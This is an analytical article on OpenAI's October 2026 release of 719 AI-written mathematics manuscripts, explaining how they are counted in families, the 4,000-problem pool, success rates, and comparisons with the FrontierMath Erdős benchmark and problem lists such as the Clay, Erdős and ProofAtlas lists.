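# The 719 results in OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release: where the problems came from and which fields they cover

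## What was released, and what the number 719 counts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, all produced by an AI model. They deal with open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An open problem is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer, and specialists had failed to answer some of these for half a century. A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, leaving 719.

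The model has no public name. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, refers to an "internal frontier model" and links those words to the company's page on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had proved that solutions of these equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI described that model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", one of its named models. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that almost every October result came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt.

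Besides the manuscripts, the repository holds computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, rules for revising and citing the papers, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and some statistics on computing time and the problems attempted. OpenAI gave no totals in the announcement itself, so readers have to do their own count, and the total depends on what they count.

### Manuscripts, families and problems

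A manuscript is one paper in the repository, with its own title, date and abstract. Its main theorem is its top-line result. OpenAI counts top-line results when it reports what share of the results a computer has checked, so a manuscript with one main theorem and a dozen supporting lemmas counts once.

OpenAI then sorted the manuscripts into result families. A family groups a main result with its consequences and any alternative proofs under one number, title and short summary. A large part of this catalogue is available as the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Judging by the titles, a family can cover more than one open problem. Family 165 covers two formulas, one due to Harary and Hill and the other to Zarankiewicz, for the fewest crossings needed to draw certain networks on a page. Mathematicians have long treated these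 as separate conjectures. Family 161 contains counterexamples to both Sidorenko's conjecture and the forcing conjecture.

Not every manuscript fully resolves its original problem. A full resolution proves or disproves the problem as its proposer stated it. A partial result settles a special case, proves a weaker statement or improves a bound, and the original problem stays open. Family 158 contains a partial result. Mathematicians have asked since 1950 how many colors are needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. The answer was known to be five, six or seven. The result in family 158 is that five colors are not enough, which is a large step but leaves six and seven possible.

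A counterexample is a specific object that shows a general statement is false. Because one exception refutes a claim about all cases, a counterexample often resolves a problem fully, but not always. Borsuk's conjecture holds that any bounded shape in *n* dimensions can be divided into *n* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai refuted it in 1993 for very high dimensions, which left open the lowest dimension in which it fails. Family 156 gives a counterexample that brings the lowest known failure down to dimension nine, which partially answers that question.

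The last term is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. To formalize a theorem, a person or model writes its statement and full proof in Lean, and the checker accepts the file only if each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms. The *OpenAI Math Collection* has a Lean badge for families with a formalization in the repository. The badge applies to the family as a whole and doesn't mean that every manuscript in it has passed the checker, so a count of badges doesn't measure the share of top-line results that have been formalized.

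### From 722 to 719 to 372

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The remaining 719 manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, a little under two per family.

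The number of manuscripts per family varies considerably between fields. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, which reflects the repository on 7 October, lists 73 manuscripts in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 in 37 for combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements, networks and colorings). With one manuscript assigned to each combinatorics family, only 13 are left over, so at least 24 of those families must consist of a single manuscript and count as one result by either measure. Combinatorics as a whole accounts for about 10% of the families in the release but about 7% of the manuscripts. Another 26 families in the collection, from logic, quantum computing, probability and a few other areas, contain 65 manuscripts, an average of two and a half each.

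719 is the number of manuscripts, each with its own main theorem. "719 problems solved" and "372 problems solved" would describe the same release in different units, neither of which corresponds exactly to a problem.

Press and commentary in the first week described the counts differently. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) stayed close to OpenAI's own usage, with 722 papers in 372 groups. In *How OpenAI Beat Math*, published in The Information, Palazzolo counted 722 research papers containing solutions "to a range of problems". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote of "722 papers on 372 open problems", treating each family as one problem, as Retraction Watch also did. Slashdot reported 372 "results" that either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them. None of these accounts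 gives 719 as a number of problems. The figure is the number of papers minus the three withdrawals, so a headline about 719 solved problems would mislabel a count of manuscripts.

"372 problems solved" also overstates how many were fully solved. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% and solved special cases in another 27%. Out of 372 families, that is roughly 234 fully solved and 100 with special cases solved. Leech and colleagues also count 78 of the 372 as counterexamples.

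Whether results are counted as families or manuscripts affects other figures too. OpenAI says "the average result" used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's high-end subscription, but its announcement does not define "result". The whole release took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours if a result is a family, or about 2,200 if it is a manuscript. Similarly, a success rate that divides 372 by the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed to the model compares families with problems, and a family may answer more than one problem.

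### One family, counted several ways

Reading a family as a single problem is often harmless. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a comment by Jake Boggan, who had worked on and off for 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a question about closed routes through certain networks. Boggan found it in the release as "problem 180". Strictly, it is family 180, but the family's title names only that conjecture.

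Family 102 is less tidy. Its title is "The Unique Games Conjecture and optimal approximation thresholds". The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to a certain kind of constraint puzzle. The family begins with these four manuscripts:

- *The Unique Games Theorem*, with a proof of the conjecture itself.
- *A Direct Proof of Optimal Max-Cut Hardness*. Max-Cut is the task of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.
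- *The Factor-Two Hardness Threshold for Vertex Cover*. Here the task is to choose the fewest nodes that touch every link.
- *Constant-factor hardness of Min-UnCut*, the task of dividing the nodes so that as few links as possible stay inside a group.

Each of the last three is a theorem that getting within a certain factor of the best answer is NP-hard. This means that no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The family's summary adds another such theorem for directed feedback vertex set, the problem of removing the fewest nodes needed to break every loop in a network of one-way links.

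This is one result if you count families and at least four if you count manuscripts. Counting each question in the summary that a specialist might have posed separately gives five: the conjecture, Max-Cut, Vertex Cover, Min-UnCut and directed feedback vertex set.

There is also a case for counting family 102 as one result. Computer scientists had shown years before that hardness of this kind for all four tasks would follow from the Unique Games Conjecture. Once the conjecture is proved, the other four answers need almost no further work, and on this view counting them as separate solved problems would inflate the total. But the manuscripts on the four tasks do not rely on the conjecture. According to the family's summary, they are independent, direct reductions from older, well-established hardness results. The proof of the Max-Cut theorem could therefore still be valid if the proof of the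 conjecture contained an error. This gives a mathematician who wants to know how much of family 102 is reliable a reason to count the proofs separately, though it matters much less to a historian listing the famous questions solved in 2026.

The opposite kind of dependence also occurs in the release. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof in family 004 that none can relies on two other new results from the same release. It is fair to count those manuscripts as separate successes, since each has its own theorem, but if either of the two supporting results failed, the proof in family 004 would fail as it stands. The three withdrawals on 7 October followed this pattern.

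### Family numbers and later changes

The *OpenAI Math Collection* contains 372 families, but their numbers run up to 376, which belongs to a result on universal computation in fluid flows. At least four numbers between 1 and 376 must therefore be unused. Two of these are probably 123 and 163, which are missing from the otherwise unbroken runs for theoretical computer science (102 to 142) and combinatorics (155 to 192).

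OpenAI published a protocol for revising papers and said it would add formalizations as it obtained them, but neither changes the number of manuscripts. According to Leech and colleagues, 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, in addition to the three that OpenAI withdrew. Repaired manuscripts stay in the catalogue. At least one file is dated after the release. It is a manuscript on elliptic curves, dated 7 October, and one of two that the proof on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on. It is probably a revision rather than an addition, because the proof that uses it is dated 6 October. If so, the catalogue still had 719 manuscripts in 372 families on 10 October 2026, the same as three days earlier.

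## How OpenAI chose the problems and how many it tried

The source of an open problem can mean the person who posed it, a list that records it, or the place where OpenAI found it before giving it to the model. The question in family 158, for example, is how many colors the plane needs. It is usually called the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, after two mathematicians. It is also number 508 on erdosproblems.com, a website where Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects the questions of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of them. Erdős did not pose this one, but the site also includes other people's problems that he liked and popularized, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI could have found the question on Bloom's site, in a textbook, or in any of the papers about it.

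OpenAI has disclosed little about where it found its problems. It has mostly reported how many it posed and how the model worked on them.

### The pool and the procedure

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to TechSpot and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which both attribute the figure to the company. In its announcement, OpenAI named no list, book, survey or person as the source of the problems and gave no rule for including or excluding them. It also appears not to have published the full set of 4,000.

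OpenAI said it tests its models on mathematics because it considers such evaluation important for developing scientific tools faster, a reason that would fit almost any selection of problems. It held to this position even though an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which it had consulted about the release, had asked developers to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems.

You can recover part of the pool from the published results, since OpenAI presumably posed most of the problems that the model solved. The other nine tenths or so, on which the model produced nothing that OpenAI published, remain unknown. Leech and colleagues describe the pool as 4,000 "major" open problems, but outsiders can't check whether the problems are major without the list.

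Nearly every result came from one prompt to one agent, a model that works through a long task by itself. Dent (2026) writes "most results" in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, while other reports use "almost all". The Navier–Stokes proof of September took a much larger effort, which Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, put at 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing.

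If OpenAI's description is right, no mathematician steered the model partway through a typical proof. The description doesn't cover how much help the prompt contained. A prompt can only state the problem, or it can also suggest a method, point to the relevant papers, or hint that the conjecture is false. At most ten of the prompts are public. Leech and colleagues say that ten of the proofs come with their prompts, but OpenAI's announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning and no prompts.

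The description also applies only to the run that produced the result. If OpenAI gave the same prompt to five separate agents and one found a proof, it would still be true that the result came from one prompt to one agent.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and costs $100 to $1,000. That is cheap for a research paper, but the average leaves out any time the model spent on the 3,600 or so problems that produced no result.

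As a rough correction, if every problem in the pool cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 families. The true cost per family is probably higher, because an agent can stop once it finds a proof but otherwise continues until it gives up or reaches a limit.

The best-documented exception to the standard procedure is one of the most famous results in the release, the model's 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros of this function govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial ones at real part 1/2. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says in the repository that this result did not come from its standard procedure. They take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

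It is unclear whether the average includes that result. A single 1,000-hour run, spread over 372 families, would add 2.7 hours to the average, and the typical result would then have needed less than 20 minutes. OpenAI's announcement gives the average but not the spread.

### The success rate

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9.3%, and this is the ratio that Leech and colleagues report. Other numerators are possible:

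| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Families that fully resolve a problem | about 234 | 6% |
| Families that resolve a problem or a special case of it | about 334 | 8% |
| All families | 372 | 9% |
| All manuscripts | 719 | 18% |

The 18% figure is the least useful of these because it divides the number of papers by the number of problems, so an alternative proof of the same theorem counts as another success. The 9% figure also mixes units, though less badly, because one family can answer more than one problem. Family 165, for example, includes two crossing-number conjectures.

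Still, if each family answers at least one of the problems posed and no manuscript answers more than one, the model made progress on between 9% and 18% of the pool. The true figure is probably closer to 9%, since many families consist of a single manuscript and others include several proofs of one theorem. These percentages also depend on the size of the pool, which is a round number. The lower figure would be 10.6% with 3,500 problems and 8.3% with 4,500.

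These uncertainties are small compared with the uncertainty about how hard the problems were. Bloom has criticized people who use his Erdős problems website to measure AI. The problems on it vary greatly in difficulty, importance, and how much work anyone had put into them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and that they were solved with simple modifications of well-known techniques. Others were famous, such as the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

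Suppose a pool contains 400 neglected questions and 3,600 well-studied ones. A model that solves 90% of the neglected questions and one in 300 of the well-studied ones solves 372 in total, or 9.3%. A model that solves 9.3% of 4,000 equally hard problems has the same success rate but is a much better mathematician. OpenAI's model is clearly not like the first, because the release contains too many questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. How far it is from the second depends on the 3,600 problems that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

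Duplicates are a further difficulty, because open problems tend to come in clusters: a general conjecture, its first unproved case, a weaker version, a version for a similar kind of object. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, which included parts and variants of the same problem. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. A pool with many such variants can produce several successes from one good idea or several failures from one hard problem.

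OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how many attempts per problem the 9% solve rate reflects. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each run, it will solve it at least once in five independent runs about 87% of the time. A 9% rate on the first try would therefore be considerably more impressive than a 9% rate after ten tries.

OpenAI may also have left out solved problems. The numerator counts only published results, and OpenAI did not commit in the announcement to publishing every success. It might have held back a proof because someone found the answer in an old paper, because nobody had managed to check it, or because it wanted to announce the result separately, as it did with Navier–Stokes. Such omissions would make the published rate too low.

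Counting partial results, on the other hand, makes the 9% figure look better than a strict pass-or-fail test would, unless OpenAI decided in advance what would count as progress. Special cases make up about 27% of the families, and a long attempt that fails at its original goal often still contains some theorem worth stating.

For the same reasons, it's hard to conclude much from the fall from 45%, the rate that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate could have fallen because the problems were harder, even if the model was no worse.

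### A list fixed in advance

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, had made a more general version of this complaint in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, he said that most evidence about AI in mathematics had not come from controlled conditions, and he identified four problems. First, developers announce successes but not failures, so their success rates are unknown. Second, they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. Third, the people running these projects tend to know a lot of mathematics, and without the prompts and exchanges it's unclear how much they steered the search. Fourth, some or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems.

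The October release is an improvement on the first two counts. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company said each had cost less than $2,000 but not how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In October it gave the total number of problems it had tried. The use of a single prompt is some reassurance about human guidance, though most of the prompts are unpublished.

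Contamination is harder to assess. Using open problems rules out the worst case, in which a model copies a complete solution. But a new proof may be anything from a new idea to a small adjustment of a published proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can need considerable time to tell which. Nobody can compare OpenAI's model with a competitor's on the same 4,000 problems without having those problems.

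Adamczewski and Bloom's own answer was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Epoch AI, the research group where Adamczewski works, measures AI progress and released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's manuscripts appeared. Bloom's website then held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 68 conjectures for the benchmark, about a tenth of the unsolved problems.

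His main criterion was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He also tried to avoid duplicates by choosing problems where solving one would not immediately solve another. He acknowledges that the choice is subjective. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favorite subject of his. These are sets of whole numbers in which all the sums of two members are different.

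The 68 conjectures correspond to 65 numbered problems on the website. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem accounts for three of the conjectures, one for each possible answer (five, six and seven), because every task has to be a statement that a model can prove or disprove. The result in family 158 therefore disproves one of the 68, the conjecture that the answer is five.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must write a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly the statement Bloom approved, so proving only a special case doesn't count.

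Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. An early version of GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%). Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. The internal model behind the October release was not among the five.

GPT-6 Astra's two successes were problems 126 and 74. For problem 126, at a cost of $247, it proved that the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers must together have many more than log *n* different prime factors. Problem 74, which cost $218, deals with infinite networks that are nearly bipartite, meaning you can almost divide the nodes into two groups with no links inside either group. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colors if linked nodes must have different colors. GPT-6 Astra showed that three colors are enough once the network is close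 enough to bipartite.

A third solution narrowly missed selection. It was to Problem 1 on Bloom's website, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The problem concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

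The run on problem 1, a 95-year-old conjecture, cost $405. Epoch AI had metered it at another model's prices, which were about half of GPT-6 Astra's, so the agent was able to exceed the spending limit. When Epoch AI recalculated the costs, it removed the problem from the score, so the 3% counts only problems solved within the limit.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which it did not count toward the score. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, problem 74 in all six, problem 126 in all four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. That makes five of the 68, or 7%, compared with the 3% it scored with fewer attempts and smaller budgets.

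The additional solutions were more expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them.

The benchmark's largest weakness is probably the Lean requirement. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in a form the checker accepts, especially if the argument depends on a theorem not yet in Lean's library. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The scores may therefore underestimate how much mathematics these models can do. They also cover only the kinds of mathematics that Erdős and Bloom like.

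GPT-6 Astra's 3% can't be compared directly with the October release's 9%, because the October model is stronger, OpenAI counted partial results and proofs it had not formalized, and Bloom had deliberately picked hard problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides one rough comparison. It reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. GPT-6 Astra had already solved five in Epoch AI's own attempts, which leaves twelve. If the release accounts for all twelve, OpenAI's model solved 12 of the 63 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve, or 19%. If other people solved some of them first, the figure is lower.

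A result near 19% on a list that Bloom chose would be good evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI reached 9% by filling its pool with easy questions. It would be weaker evidence than a benchmark score, because Bloom's list had been public for five weeks when the manuscripts appeared and OpenAI could have made as many attempts on it as it liked.

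## The problem lists on which the solved problems stand

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems that range from seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize, to a catalogue of 57,410. Many of the questions in the October release appear on at least one such list. A match shows that someone recorded the question, but not that OpenAI took it from that list.

The sizes of the lists give a weak clue about where the pool of roughly 4,000 problems came from. Bloom's Erdős website has about 650 unsolved problems, an AI-made ranking called the "top 500" had 1,273 candidates, and a recent list for theoretical computer science has about 500 entries. Together these come to about 2,400, counting duplicates. Even if OpenAI had posed all of them, the other 1,600 would have had to come from elsewhere, perhaps directly from research papers.

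### The Clay and Hilbert problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, published seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and promised a million dollars for each. Its scientific advisers chose famous central questions that had resisted solution for decades. David Hilbert had drawn up his own 23 problems a century earlier, around a lecture he gave in Paris in 1900. On 7 October the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), picked out the most famous problems in OpenAI's catalogue. Five of the families it describes touch one of these two lists:

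| Listed problem | List | Family | What the family proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Clay, and part of Hilbert's eighth | 003 | The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 |
| Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Clay | 002 and 006 | The full formula for almost all "quadratic twists" (close relatives) of every elliptic curve over the rationals |
| Hodge conjecture | Clay | 032 | The conjecture for CM abelian varieties, an unusually symmetric class of shapes |
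| Hilbert's tenth problem | Hilbert | 004 | No algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions |

None of the five solves the listed problem beside it. The results on the Clay problems are special cases or weaker statements, so the release leaves the prize problems open. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked about solutions in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the answer in 1970. Later mathematicians asked the same question about fractions. Family 004 fully resolves this later question, but the question isn't on Hilbert's list, so crediting the release with "a Hilbert problem" stretches the term.

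The Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of OpenAI's September announcement, are also on the Clay list. The prize question is whether smooth flows can break down. Family 376 in the October catalogue covers a different topic, universal computation in fluid flows with an outside force.

### The Erdős problems

Bloom's website is less selective than Clay's list, since it accepts any question that Erdős posed or popularized, however easy. The tracking site *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 1,221 problems in Bloom's database shortly before the October release, 576 of them resolved. It also counted 318 problems with a solution in Lean.

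Erdős posed his questions in papers, letters and conversations, and he sometimes left out conditions he must have thought obvious. Anyone who writes such a question in Lean has to add them. For example, Problem 123 concerns three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The question is whether every large number is a sum of distinct products of powers of *a*, *b* and *c*, where no product in the sum divides another. The literal answer is no, because *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 produces only the number 1. As Snyder reports in *Star Fleet Math*, an AI system called Star Fleet proved the version in which all three numbers are greater than 1, which is surely the one Erdős meant.

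The wording also affects the number of problems. *Open problems* (2026), an online catalogue that offers bounties for Lean proofs, splits problem 14 into two parts, each with its own Lean statement, and marks both as solved. The catalogue therefore has two solved problems where Bloom's numbering has one.

### Three matches in detail

**Reciprocal sums (family 159).** Problem 3 on Bloom's website is whether every set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must, in the wording of *Open problems*, "contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions". An arithmetic progression is a run of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. The conjecture applies to the primes, whose reciprocals have an infinite sum, but not to the squares, whose reciprocals have a finite sum. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the case of the primes in 2004. Erdős had offered $5,000 for the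 general statement, and 机器之心 reports that family 159 proves it, with a Lean formalization.

The family's title pairs the conjecture with "quasipolynomial Szemerédi bounds", and the connection between the two is short enough to follow. Let *r<sub>k</sub>*(*N*) be the size of the largest set of whole numbers up to *N* that contains no progression of *k* terms. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that *r<sub>k</sub>*(*N*)/*N* shrinks to zero as *N* grows. Erdős's conjecture follows if it shrinks fast enough:

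1. Take a set with no *k*-term progression and cut it at the powers of two.
2. Between 2<sup>*j*</sup> and 2<sup>*j*+1</sup> the set has at most *r<sub>k</sub>*(2<sup>*j*</sup>) members, and each has a reciprocal of at most 1/2<sup>*j*</sup>.
3. This stretch therefore adds at most *r<sub>k</sub>*(2<sup>*j*</sup>)/2<sup>*j*</sup> to the sum of reciprocals.
4. If these fractions shrink quickly as *j* grows, their total is finite. A set whose reciprocals have an infinite sum must then contain a *k*-term progression, and this holds for every *k*.

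A bound such as *r<sub>k</sub>*(*N*) ≤ *N*/(log *N*)<sup>1.01</sup> would be enough to solve the listed problem. "Quasipolynomial" in this area usually means a bound like *N*·exp(−(log *N*)<sup>*c*</sup>) for some positive *c*, which is far smaller. So the family solves the listed problem and probably proves a good deal more than the problem requires.

**Coloring the plane (family 158).** Problem 508 asks how few colors are enough to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a color. Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with the help of a computer in 2018, after decades without progress on the lower bound. Самойлова (2026), in *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач*, reports that the model's proof ruling out five comes with a Lean version. Six and seven are still possible, so the problem remains open.

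**Cycle decompositions (family 181).** Erdős and Tibor Gallai asked whether you can always divide the links of a network with *n* nodes into closed loops and single leftover links, using at most a fixed multiple of *n* pieces. You can't do much better than that, because a tree-shaped network has no loops, so each of its *n* − 1 links has to be its own piece. Erdős and Gallai proved that about *n* log *n* pieces are enough. Later work brought this very close to a multiple of *n*, but a gap remained.

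The *OpenAI Math Collection* titles family 181 "The Erdős–Gallai cycle-decomposition conjecture". OpenAI tends to add a qualifier to the title when a result falls short, as in family 176, "The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture with an edge-count bound". The plain title of family 181 therefore suggests that it closes the problem, most likely with a proof, since the titles of refutations usually contain "counterexample" or "fails". This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other two matches, because titles don't always state the result. For example, family 157 refutes Hadwiger's conjecture, one of the best-known statements in graph theory, but its title is "Graph coloring, clique minors, and Colin de Verdière invariants".

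### From almost all Erdős to a small share

Before October, most of the open problems that AI had solved came from Erdős. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called answers to his questions AI's greatest mathematical successes. The most important was OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. Snyder gave Star Fleet 650 problems to attempt: 630 from Erdős, 14 from Epoch AI and the six remaining Millennium problems. All 27 of its proposed solutions are to Erdős problems.

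Convenience is part of the explanation. Bloom's website has hundreds of short questions in one place, each with a number, references and a current status. Most need little background to state, so a developer can paste one into a prompt without a specialist's help. Many also have Lean statements, which is uncommon elsewhere. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* pools questions from many sources and has Lean statements for 1,939 of them, about 3%.

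A ready-made Lean statement doesn't make a problem easy, though. The agent that settled nine of 353 Erdős statements (3%) did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work in which contributors record number patterns. It proved 44 of 492 (9%), as Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). At least for that agent, the Erdős problems were harder than the other large supply of machine-readable questions. The fame of the Erdős problems probably helped too, because solving one makes news in a way that a new fact about an obscure sequence usually doesn't.

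As people and models solved more of the problems, the site also became a scoreboard, which drew more attempts. The resolved share rose from 35.5% in the first snapshot on *Erdős problems in the AI era* to 47.2% shortly before the October release. The tracker doesn't record who or what solved each problem, so the rise can't all be credited to AI.

OpenAI had begun to work on a wider range of problems by August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers coding theory, group theory, operator algebras and lattice cryptography, among other areas. Quanta Magazine counted three Erdős problems among the ten.

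The share in October was much lower than three in ten. Of the 37 combinatorics families, only three have Erdős's name in their titles: 159, 166 (distinct distances in higher dimensions) and 181. Two more, 158 and 167 (distances between points in the plane), also answer or partly answer questions he asked or popularized. These five make up about 1% of the 372 families.

The true number is certainly higher, because the titles don't give Erdős problem numbers and many of his questions have no name. Erdős worked mostly on combinatorics and number theory, and 机器之心 counts 37 families in the first and 31 in the second. If all 68 contained a solution to an Erdős problem, the share would be 18%, which is a rough ceiling. But they include the results on the zeta function and on elliptic curves, which are unrelated to his problems. He also asked questions in geometry, analysis and set theory, so a few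 more matches could lie outside the 68. A share of 5% to 10% seems plausible.

The other nine tenths or so are more interesting because they cover a wider range of mathematics, including the quantum geometric Langlands correspondence, closed paths on curved spheres and the complexity of matrix multiplication. Until September, anyone following AI mathematics through Bloom's website had good reason to think that models were strong on short combinatorial questions and untested on most others.

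### The "top 500" of ProofAtlas

Leech and colleagues report that the release has apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in all of mathematics, and they note that AI made the ranking. The ranking comes from ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on mathematical research. The site's front page shows nine of its own results, all credited to Lech Mazur.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them two at a time. The criteria are how much a solution would matter, how central the problem is to its field, how famous it is and whether it has any practical use. A statistical model combines the results into one ranking. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have a weight of 1.00, GLM models 0.95 and DeepSeek models 0.90. To estimate the uncertainty, ProofAtlas refits the ranking 1,000 times on resampled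 comparisons. The 6 October edition had 1,273 candidate problems.

This list covers much more of mathematics than Bloom's. Of its 500 problems, 117 are in number theory and arithmetic geometry, 73 in geometry and topology, 57 in theoretical computer science, and only 34 in combinatorics and discrete geometry.

If the model did solve 90 problems on the ProofAtlas list, that is probably the best available sign that it solved important problems, because they make up 18% of a list that OpenAI didn't compile. The manuscripts on the Unique Games Conjecture are dated 23 September, so the model didn't work from the 6 October edition of the list, although ProofAtlas had published earlier editions.

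AI models judged the importance of problems that AI then solved. I don't think this circularity does much damage here, since the judges were comparing problems, not solutions. A more serious concern is that a language model learns what is important from what people have written, so it will tend to rank a famous question above an equally deep one that few people discuss. ProofAtlas makes fame one of its criteria anyway, and it warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

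The 90 also counts entries on a list, and these don't correspond one to one with families. A comparison of titles turns up four likely matches:

- Family 103 shows that a computer with very little memory gains nothing from making random choices. ProofAtlas has two entries on this question, so one family might account for two of the 90.
- Family 168 is on the combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, and ProofAtlas has an entry with nearly the same title.
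- Family 265 deals with area laws, which limit how strongly the parts of a quantum system can be entangled. ProofAtlas lists the two-dimensional case.
- Family 158 matches the entry on the chromatic number of the plane, but that problem is still open.

If Leech and colleagues included narrowed problems like the last one, fewer than 90 entries are closed. ProofAtlas' labels don't show how many are. Its 6 October edition lists 492 of the 500 as open in some form, including 243 with special cases solved and 11 with a disputed solution. Only six have a claimed resolution under review. The figure of 90 must therefore come from a separate comparison with OpenAI's catalogue.

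### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Besides its Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI keeps a list of problems that working mathematicians propose from their own research. An editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik decides which are notable enough to include. Epoch AI introduced the list in *FrontierMath* with a pilot of 14 problems and launched the full version in July 2026.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of problems. A problem in the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher in the area. A "Major Advance" would get the attention of people across a field such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any field. Contributors to the pilot guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need between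 a week and ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving their problem.

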